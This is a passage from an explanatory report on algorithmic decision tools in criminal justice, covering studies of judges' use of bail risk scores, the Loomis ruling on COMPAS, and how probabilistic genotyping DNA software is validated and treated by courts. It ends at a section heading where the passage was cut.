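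Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck alone does not explain the better judges' results. But a court would struggle to identify these judges in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had no more experience. Only a career in law enforcement clearly predicted performance, and judges with one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to use them to decide which judges should be allowed to override the algorithm.

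### What the better judges seem to know

Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the difference probably lies in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Little of that information can have come from watching the defendant, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

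The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts predicted little. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor. These facts did predict misconduct and, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, deserved weight.

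Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and ability to pay when deciding whether to require money bail, and less weight to race.

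Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the useful information to the algorithm or teaching other judges to use it. Both may be difficult because it is not fully clear why the better judges outperform the algorithm. Misconduct rates under these judges were 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm, but a model that predicted their decisions from the algorithm's inputs and the extra facts in the report reproduced almost none of this advantage. The researchers have had more success identifying some of the weaker judges' mistakes.

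### The Dane County trial

All the judges in that city saw the algorithm's recommendations, so the study could not show whether they would have decided better or worse without them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by giving a judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of bail hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. The judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which needs no deposit.

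An error meant requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. Random assignment let the researchers compare errors with and without the PSA despite the missing outcomes. Suppose 25 of every 100 defendants in each group would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, and the judge gives signature bonds to 12 of those 25 without the PSA and to 10 with it. The PSA has then prevented two errors. The researchers can calculate this difference from the released defendants alone, without knowing that 25 would commit a crime.

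The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation in about 76% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not, so deference does not explain most of the agreement.

The PSA never decided cases in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done alone. Even so, the PSA would clearly have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model that received the same facts about each defendant, would have too, and its overall error rate was higher than the judge's. Llama 3 is much weaker than today's models and was not trained on the outcomes of bail cases, so its result is weak evidence of what a current system could do.

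Whether the judge or the PSA did better overall depends on how bad each error is. The judge was clearly preferable if needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to prevent a violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to prevent a missed court date. Below those values, the evidence did not clearly favour either, even if needless bail was only a hundredth as bad as failing to prevent the misconduct.

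### Why both results can hold

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a judge or an algorithm decides better, but they did not make the same comparison.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Developed and updated locally | PSA with a local formula |
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Who saw the recommendation | All judges | The judge, in a random half of cases |
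| How the tool was compared with judges | At each judge's own release rate | At the tool's own cut-off |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |

The choice of cut-off alone could produce the disagreement. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working without it required cash bail in 25%. Suppose 25 of every 100 defendants would misbehave, and a judge requires bail from 25 people, including 10 of those who would. The judge makes 30 errors: 15 needless bails and 15 wrong releases. A score that ranks defendants slightly better might identify 11 of the 25 who would misbehave at the same bail rate, and make 28 errors. But if its cut-off requires bail from 37 people, including 15 who would misbehave, it makes 32 errors: 22 needless bails and 10 wrong releases.

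This score would do better than the judge by the method Angelova and colleagues used and worse by the method used in Dane County. Nobody knows whether the PSA, with a more lenient cut-off, would have done better than the Dane County judge. That judge, who decided cases both with and without the PSA, may also have been better than most, since Angelova and colleagues found large differences in skill among judges in one city.

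Simulations suggest that algorithms could improve bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used a more complex algorithm and differences between judges to estimate the effect of letting the algorithm choose whom to release. This could reduce crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The judges had released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The estimated gains assume that the algorithm makes the decisions. If judges can overrule it, a court will get these gains only if they follow its good recommendations.

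### Kentucky's change of default

An explicit recommendation can change judges' decisions even when they already have the prediction it is based on. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky's bail law. A checklist there gave each defendant up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Court officers could tell judges the risk level when they discussed cases by phone. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

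The checklist stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants just below 14 points, who received the new recommendation, and for those just above, who did not. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased decisions to release without money bail in these marginal cases by 30% to 40% relative to their earlier rate.

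Albright argues that the recommendation affected decisions because a judge who follows the state's advice can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Information alone should have had little effect, since most judges already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a mistake hurts a judge more if the judge departed from a recommendation. Concern about blame may also explain why the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after an unrelated violent crime, since such a crime could make leniency seem riskier to a judge's reputation.

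The Kentucky data do not prove that judges followed the recommendation because they feared blame. They may have done so out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because it was easier than giving a reason for departing from it. Each would be a form of deference, but the remedies would differ, since protecting judges from criticism would help only if they feared it.

The recommendation also reflected a policy choice about how much risk to accept, a choice that could not be derived from the checklist. About 90% of defendants scored below 14, but only 32% of all defendants were released without money bail before the law. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4. A judge who followed the new advice was therefore deferring to legislators' views on acceptable risk as well as to a prediction.

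Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the same law's effect on bail-setting faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A short trial of a recommendation can therefore overstate its long-term effect.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia also departed often from a risk tool, and that its influence declined over time. The state introduced the tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been imprisoned, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that the people imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption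 fails if judges imprison people for good reasons that the score leaves out.

A judge's departure from the tool's advice is harder to call a mistake at sentencing than at bail. Sentencing judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as future risk, so one who gives a young offender a shorter sentence might agree that the offender is likely to reoffend but think them less to blame. Some departures are harder to defend. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest.

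Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, and they see little evidence that judges rely on them too much. A 2019 review that they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The Kentucky result is a reason not to dismiss deference, because a tool with a modest average effect can still have a large effect in borderline cases.

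### State v. Loomis

Defendants have more reason to worry about judges deferring to a risk score when nobody in court can see how the score works. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

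The report containing the scores carried a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and listed risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

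Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs. He also objected that COMPAS used group data and his sex to assess him. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the report, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong. But even if the answers were correct, poor hidden weights could still make the score wrong.

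The court did not establish that COMPAS was accurate. It cited favourable and unfavourable studies but said it could not judge their reliability, and it noted that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so COMPAS did not have to pass a reliability test like the one DNA software faces before trial.

Instead, the court limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

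- the developer has kept the method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- it compares offenders with a national sample, without a validation study for Wisconsin
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, given Loomis's record and the alleged shooting, but he gave this account only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are poor at judging what influenced their decisions.

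In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. An appeals court would struggle to enforce that distinction, because a judge who has relied heavily on a score can usually cite other reasons from the file, such as the seriousness of the crime.

### Whether the warnings work

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who had reoffended. Simplifying the language of the warnings or adding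 that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made little difference.

A stronger version did change decisions, but for the worse. When participants also saw striking graphical warnings, learned whether their answers were right and had an incentive to be accurate, they followed the advice less often, but they were more likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth. Experienced judges might respond differently, and the participants were deciding on bail, not sentences. Even so, the Wisconsin warnings all describe general weaknesses of the tool, and a judge who takes them seriously still has no way to tell which defendants it has scored wrongly.

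## How DNA mixture software works and how it has been tested

The program that linked Hunter Anderson to a gun evaluates a vast number of ways in which several people's DNA could have produced the same laboratory result. Unlike the points in the Public Safety Assessment, which a judge could add up, this calculation can't be done by hand, so courts and crime laboratories have to rely on tests of the software.

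### DNA from several people

A forensic DNA profile covers about two dozen places in the genome, called loci. At each locus, a short DNA sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each version of a locus is called an allele and is named after its number of repeats. Everyone inherits two alleles at each locus, so someone of type 12,13 has 12 repeats on one copy and 13 on the other.

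The laboratory copies these sequences millions of times, and an instrument displays the result as a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects how much of that allele was present. When a sample contains plenty of DNA from one person, each locus shows one or two clear peaks, and different laboratories reach the same answer.

A gun may carry only a few cells from each of several people. Four peaks at a locus could come from two people with no alleles in common, or from three or more who share some. When there is too little DNA to copy reliably, an allele can be missing from the chart, which analysts call drop-out. Copying also creates stutter, small false peaks that are usually one repeat away from a real allele. A stutter peak can look the same as an allele from someone who left very little DNA.

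Analysts in the United States commonly used a manual method called the combined probability of inclusion. They listed the visible alleles and calculated what share of the population had no alleles outside the list. This method ignores peak heights and works only if no allele has dropped out, so analysts left out loci with peaks below a threshold. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) argues that such thresholds discard a lot of identifying information. Perlin's company sells TrueAllele, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also prefers software. Its review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool, provided that tests on similarly complex samples support its use.

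### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

The analyst makes several decisions before the program runs:

- which peaks to count, usually by setting a minimum height
- how many people contributed to the mixture
- which two hypotheses to compare, typically that the suspect and one unknown person contributed, or that two unknown people did
- which population's allele frequencies to use.

The program then proposes a combination of DNA types for the contributors, along with how much DNA each person left and how degraded it was. It predicts the peaks that this combination would produce and compares them with the real chart. Many programs repeat this thousands of times with different combinations and give more weight to those that fit better. They then use the weights to calculate how probable the chart is under each hypothesis.

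Suppose an analyst examines one locus in a mixture from a phone and assumes that the DNA came from the phone's owner and one other person. The owner's type is 12,13. The chart shows peaks with heights of 1,000 at allele 12, 1,200 at allele 13 and 200 at allele 16. If the 16 is not a false peak, it must have come from the other person. The extra height at 13 suggests that this person also has a 13, but other types are possible. In the table, the weight shows how well each type explains the peaks compared with the type that explains them best. The numbers are invented.

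| Other person's type | Share of population | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,16 | 6% | 1.0 | 0.060 |
| 12,16 | 4% | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| 16,16 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 16 and an allele that dropped out | 8% | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Total | 19% | | 0.082 |

If the suspect's type is 13,16, the likelihood ratio is 1.0 ÷ 0.082, or about 12. This means the peaks are about 12 times as probable if the other contributor was the suspect as if it was an unrelated person chosen at random. A suspect of type 16,18 would get a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.082, or about 1.2, which is almost neutral. A manual method that required every allele to be visible would have had to exclude this suspect or leave out the locus.

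The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so the combined ratio can be enormous. A ratio of 4 at each of 20 loci gives a combined ratio of about 1.1 trillion.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example in which the same data from two loci give four different ratios. The ratio is 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim's DNA is in the mixture, and 8 if the alternative source of the DNA is the suspect's untested brother. Both figures are valid because they compare different pairs of hypotheses.

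### Why a ratio of one million is not a million-to-one chance of guilt

A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence under two hypotheses, not the probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Nearly every cow has four legs, but that does not make a four-legged animal almost certain to be a cow.

A juror has to multiply the ratio by the odds before the DNA test to get the odds that the suspect contributed. Suppose 2 million other people could equally well have left the DNA. The odds start at 2 million to 1 against the suspect being the contributor, and a ratio of one million reduces them to 2 to 1 against, which is a one-in-three chance that the DNA is the suspect's. The odds would be a million to one in favour only if the other evidence had already made the suspect as likely as not to be the contributor.

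Even knowing for certain whose DNA was found would not establish guilt. People shed DNA constantly, and after a handshake one person can leave the other's DNA on an object the other never touched. The ratio does not show how or when the DNA got there.

### Testing the software on known mixtures

Developers and laboratories test these programs by mixing DNA from known people. They vary the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and each person's share of it, then calculate likelihood ratios for people who contributed and people who did not. The developer normally does a developmental validation first. Each laboratory must then do an internal validation with its own equipment before using the program in real cases.

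A false inclusion is a ratio above 1 for someone whose DNA is not in the mixture, and a false exclusion is a ratio below 1 for someone whose DNA is. Both are more likely when there is little DNA or when people share many alleles, as relatives do. Some laboratories reduce both kinds of error by reporting ratios close to 1 as inconclusive. New York City's laboratory did this for ratios from 0.001 to 1,000.

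Some of these tests are large. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) reports more than 2,600 analyses of over 280 mixtures of DNA from two to five people. According to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a validation of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, covered 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and found consistent performance.

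Such tests can show how often a program's ratio favors the wrong hypothesis, but not whether a particular ratio is the right size. Butler and colleagues stress that no sample has a single true ratio for comparison, because the ratio depends on the model and the assumptions.

Researchers can instead check whether a program's ratios are calibrated, or about right on average. If they are, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. Testing a ratio of one billion in this way takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, and testing the ratio of 11.5 trillion in Anderson's case would take more than 11.5 trillion. A 2024 study of STRmix in three laboratories published 56,857 such comparisons. Even if all were independent and none had given a high ratio, researchers could conclude only that the true rate of high ratios among non-contributors was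 probably below about one in 19,000.

Researchers can simulate non-contributors and concentrate on the rare profiles most likely to give high likelihood ratios. This needs far fewer tests, but it relies on assumptions about how common those profiles are. Validation can therefore give good evidence that a program rarely incriminates the wrong person with a certain kind of sample, but much weaker evidence that a ratio should be 11.5 trillion rather than 11.5 billion.

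### What outside reviewers could establish

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) judged that the studies published by then supported using the software only on mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Researchers have since tested more complex mixtures.

NIST first planned to assess how reliable mixture interpretation was overall. After public comments on a 2021 draft, Butler and colleagues decided that this was not feasible, largely because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare results with. Their final review, published in December 2024, covered 72 published studies of the software and 20 summaries of laboratories' internal validations. Many of these did not give the individual likelihood ratios or show how much the contributors' DNA overlapped. Butler and colleagues concluded that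 the public validation data are not detailed enough for outsiders to assess reliability independently.

The software may still be reliable. Laboratories hold more data than they publish, and auditors review their validation studies. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their studies privately, but Butler and colleagues declined because this would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST.

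The usual tests of analysts provide little reassurance about difficult cases, because most use samples from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. Results varied much more in a harder test. Participants who analysed a four-person mixture with drop-out estimated that it contained between three and five people. Their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸, and there were seven false exclusions. Some of the variation arose because participants used different programs and compared different hypotheses.

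In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five internal validations of STRmix. Although 91 American laboratories use the program, these were the only reports they could find in a public repository. They judged that all five could pass as compliant with a 2020 national standard if it was read generously, but none used the program's failures to define which kinds of DNA sample it should not analyse. Maryland's state police did not state in advance what error rate would be too high. They recorded false inclusion rates of up to 1.3% and false exclusion rates of up to 16%, and concluded that the program had performed as expected.

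The reports also left part of the analysts' work untested. In Maryland and Palm Beach, the program received the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. New York City's laboratory did use analysts' estimates, and they undercounted the people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Several false exclusions followed. The report said that a trained analyst would notice some of the program's odd results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts would.

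Five reports are a small sample, and three predate the standard. Two members of Jin's team, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software. But readers can easily check the team's criticism by looking for a stated limit on use in each report.

### When two programs disagree

In a California drug case, STRmix and TrueAllele analysed DNA from the same plastic bag. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that both results favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the DNA. But STRmix's ratio in favour of that hypothesis was 24, while TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. On a verbal scale that American laboratories use, 24 is "limited support" and anything above one million is "very strong support".

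Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, attributed the gap to differences in the programs' models, their estimates of each person's share of the DNA and the minimum peak height. Both developers replied that the minimum peak height was the main cause. The laboratory using STRmix ignored peaks below 40 units, which left 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks. In a commentary on Thompson's paper, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) reran STRmix with other minimums.

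| Minimum peak height | Peaks STRmix used | Ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (the reported result) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

They conclude that STRmix gave about the same answer as TrueAllele when it was given more data. The difference in data therefore explains most of the gap, but it does not show that the larger ratio is better. In *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), STRmix's developers point out that a lower minimum peak height also lets in more false peaks, and that nobody can tell from a real case whether the extra peaks improved the result. Laboratories therefore set the minimum in advance.

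The ratio also depended on the assumed number of contributors. With a minimum of 25 units, STRmix gave a ratio of about 125,000 in favour of exclusion when its developers assumed two contributors, and 20 when they assumed three. The developers saw no evidence of a third person. They objected to rerunning a case with different assumptions because analysts might choose the answer they preferred. That is a real danger, but a court that sees only one ratio cannot tell how much it depends on the assumptions. Analysts could reduce the danger by deciding which alternatives to run before they see any results.

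Larger comparisons suggest that such gaps are common but usually do not change the conclusion. Butler and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Greenspoon and colleagues that made 152 comparisons between STRmix and TrueAllele. The programs' ratios differed by a factor of at least 10,000 in 26% of the comparisons, but the difference was likely to affect the conclusion about a person in only 9% of all comparisons. In the most extreme case, a four-person mixture, TrueAllele's ratio was below one in ten million and STRmix's was above one million. The programs disagreed most about people who had left little DNA.

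When two programs disagree, at least one ratio may be misleading, but the disagreement doesn't show which. STRmix's developers compare the programs to two weather forecasters who make different predictions. Listeners can learn whom to trust only from the forecasters' records, much as Goldman's novice does. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023) argues that only calibration can show which program is reliable. Agreement between the programs also proves little if both used the same wrong number of contributors.

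### Known faults in the code

A program can also give a wrong ratio because of a mistake or an undisclosed function in its code. The most serious known example is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used from 2010. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) examines a function in FST that dropped some of the data. The function took effect in 104 of the 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study, and skewed results towards falsely including people whose DNA was absent. In some kinds of mixture, dropping data could also favour the defendant.

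The function came to light in 2016, when Nathaniel Adams read FST's code for the defence in a federal gun case. For more than five years, defence teams had asked for an expert review without success, while the authorities used FST in over 1,300 cases, according to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and publications. In the gun case, FST had given ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for another, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

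Known faults in STRmix have had smaller effects. STRmix told users in a letter that version 1.08 and earlier had counted a suspect's alleles twice in certain calculations. A later fault changed ratios mainly in Queensland, Australia. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* reports that this fault caused no known false inclusions and required an unusual set of circumstances that developmental validation had not specifically tested. A change in version 2.3 introduced another fault, which affected rare cases with several missing alleles.

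These faults were discovered after laboratories had started using the program, and the developer disclosed them. STRmix (2016) reported that the developer had found seven profiles, out of about 3,700, that needed further review. In five, the ratio fell by a factor of about ten, and in the other two the strength of the evidence dropped one level on the verbal scale. The developer concluded that no reports needed correcting.

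In a 2021 study described by Butler and colleagues, researchers compared a third program, EuroForMix, with STRmix on the same samples. They traced some of the differences to a mistake in how EuroForMix handled stutter.

### Reading the code or testing the program

Critics want independent experts to verify the code. Developers answer that tests on samples from known contributors catch any important error, because it would produce wrong likelihood ratios. Courts have disagreed about when defendants may have the code examined.

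FST is the critics' best example. The laboratory had validated the software, but *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) describes later changes to the code. The tests therefore offered no assurance about the version used in court. But rerunning the validation samples could have exposed the changes, which affected nearly a quarter of those samples. The laboratory would have had to compare individual ratios before and after, because the number of false inclusions might have changed too little to notice.

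The Queensland fault is a clearer failure of testing, because the tests had not covered the circumstances that triggered it. Independent reviewers might have spotted it by reading the code, but that is no guarantee either, since STRmix's developer says that several parties had checked the code significantly. EuroForMix's code is public, yet a comparison of results, rather than a review of the code, exposed its fault.

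The developers' claim also depends on which errors "matter". A likelihood ratio that is ten times too high will rarely change a case if the correct figure is in the trillions, but it might if the correct figure is 50. None of the known STRmix faults appears to have incriminated an innocent person, though a false inclusion in a real case could go unnoticed.

Neither approach covers the whole process. An expert could verify every line of STRmix's code without discovering that analysts undercount the people in a mixture or that a laboratory's minimum peak height is badly chosen. Tests catch these problems only if they include the analysts and use samples like those in real cases.

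Rerunning known samples after every update is easier than reviewing code, which is expensive and needs rare expertise. STRmix (2020) reran known samples when it investigated a fault in version 2.3.07. The corrected version gave similar ratios for people who had contributed, but the ratios for people who had not were more variable. A laboratory that installs an update without this check is relying on tests of the previous version.

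## How courts have ruled on DNA mixture software

Before a jury can hear a disputed DNA result, a judge has to decide whether the program that produced it is reliable enough. Few judges could test the program or follow its mathematics. American courts use two legal standards to decide this, and both lead judges to rely on what scientists think of the software.

### The Frye and Daubert tests

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector. Under this test, courts admit evidence from a scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. New York still uses the test. The judge has to decide only whether the relevant experts believe the technique works, not whether it does.

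In 1993 the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* replaced Frye in the federal courts and told judges to assess reliability themselves. They usually consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often it errs, what standards govern it and whether specialists generally accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence adds that the expert must be qualified, work from sufficient facts and apply the method reliably to the case. The side offering the evidence must show that it probably meets these conditions. Most states now use a similar test. New Jersey moved its criminal courts from Frye to a Daubert-like test in 2023, in Chief Justice Rabner's opinion in *New Jersey v. Olenowski*.

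Judges must do more under Daubert than under Frye. But a judge who cannot assess a statistical model still has to look for signs that specialists approve of it, which come mostly from peer reviewers, standards bodies and laboratories. The outcome can then depend on whom the judge counts as a specialist. A community made up only of a technique's users will nearly always approve of it, as polygraph examiners generally do of the polygraph, while a very broad community might never reach agreement.

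### United States v. Anderson

The appeals court in Hunter Anderson's case, the Third Circuit, found that all five Daubert factors favoured TrueAllele.

Researchers can run TrueAllele on mixtures of known DNA, which the court considered enough to make it testable. Anderson's lawyers also had access to the algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory and a log of changes to the source code. They asked for the source code too, but Bove refused because the question was whether outsiders could test the program, and they could do that without reading the code.

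This reasoning works for faults that appear often, such as the dropped data in New York's FST, but less well for rare ones, such as the STRmix error in Queensland. However, one of Anderson's experts had already examined TrueAllele's code under a court order in another case, *United States v. Ellis*. The expert wanted more access than that order gave, but did not identify a specific fault at Anderson's hearing.

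The court relied on Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics and a government witness, for evidence on error rates. In the 2014 Virginia study he led, the false-positive rate was 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Perlin estimated that human analysts err 2% to 6% of the time. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he put the chance of a false positive at about one in 146 trillion. No experiment could confirm that figure. It depends on the statistical model being right and excludes mistakes such as swapped samples, which happen far more often than once in 146 trillion cases.

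A defence expert testified that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. The court dismissed this as speculation because nobody had shown that the average applied to TrueAllele. Showing that is hard without full access to the code, though the expert who had read some of it in *Ellis* had some opportunity to do so.

Two published standards, from 2015 and 2020, cover the validation of such software. Cybergenetics gave its own account of how it met the 2020 standard, and the court left any dispute about that for trial. Anderson also objected that nobody had shown the State Police laboratory was set up for TrueAllele. The court answered that the laboratory had only copied and measured the DNA, which is older work with its own standards, and that Anderson had not challenged those steps in the original motion. The objection still has some force, because results can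 vary with a laboratory's equipment, which is why laboratories validate the software on their own equipment.

Eight of the 42 validation studies had been peer reviewed, including one that tested mixtures of DNA from as many as ten people. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight. The court thought this mattered little because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. But peer reviewers rarely repeat the tests described in a paper, so a founder's peer-reviewed study is weaker evidence than one done by independent researchers.

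The last factor was general acceptance. The court cited TrueAllele's many users, its earlier admission as evidence, and its use by more than 250 criminal defence teams. Anderson's experts replied that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept it. The court held that their opinion did not count because the relevant community was forensic DNA identification. It had drawn similarly narrow boundaries before, and it feared that including software engineers would leave no obvious place to stop, since most sciences use software. One possible limit would be to include them only when the program itself draws the disputed inference, as TrueAllele does, rather than merely storing or displaying data.

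The court also addressed *United States v. Russell*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about STRmix. The trial judge had not held a reliability hearing, and the Ninth Circuit found that this error was not harmless, largely because of NIST's draft review. Bove gave *Russell* little weight, partly because it lacked the kind of record that Anderson's hearing had produced. NIST had also dropped the draft's criticism about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. In its final review, NIST kept the criticism that outsiders lack the data to assess reliability independently, but the court said that further outside review had never been decisive under *Daubert*.

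The court left several disputes to cross-examination at trial, including who wrote the studies and whether Cybergenetics met the 2020 standard. Anderson pleaded guilty, so no jury heard them. *Ellis* also ended in a guilty plea. Most federal convictions come from pleas, so juries often never hear the disputes that judges leave to them.

### Whether the defence can read the code

Most courts asked to grant access to TrueAllele's code have refused. The Third Circuit cited rulings from Pennsylvania in 2012, Nebraska in 2019 and New York in 2022. In the New York case, *People v. Wakefield*, the state's highest court also upheld the program under the Frye test.

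In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access to Cybergenetics' code under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The prosecution had cited courts elsewhere that had accepted TrueAllele, but none of them had addressed Pickett's concerns. The New Jersey court called this body of authority a "house of cards". It ruled that the defence was entitled to investigate whether TrueAllele was reliable, but did not decide that question itself.

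A protective order addresses much of the developer's worry about competitors, and the order in *Ellis* shows that this can work. But access does not settle whether the software is reliable, as a later New Jersey case shows. Paul Caneiro was accused of murdering four members of a family and setting fire to their house. Before trial, the defence challenged DNA results from STRmix. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) admitted the results after twelve days of testimony and argument, with seven experts for the prosecution and five for the defence.

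The defence's computer scientists said a comprehensive review of STRmix was essential, but none had completed one for the hearing. Nathaniel Adams, who had found the undisclosed function in FST, criticised STRmix's documentation. One specification required the number of contributors to be nonzero, when it should have required a positive integer. The program already rejected negative numbers, so Lemieux concluded that the criticism concerned the documentation and not the software.

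Adams argued that a review process that missed such an obvious mistake might have missed less obvious ones. That is a reason to look further, but weak evidence that the program gives wrong answers. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2025) had argued that STRmix is both a method of interpreting DNA and a piece of software, so specialists in both fields should help judge it. Lemieux did consider software engineering, unlike the Third Circuit, but found no conclusive evidence that STRmix fell short of that field's accepted standards.

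Lemieux also rejected the defence's definition of an error, which was any likelihood ratio above 1 for a non-contributor. He reasoned that a non-contributor who shares many alleles with the mixture should get a ratio above 1, because the program cannot tell identical alleles apart. This is correct, but if every high ratio for a non-contributor can be attributed to shared alleles, counting false inclusions no longer tests the program. A court would then need to know whether such ratios are as rare as they would be with a calibrated program.

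### Results that judges have excluded

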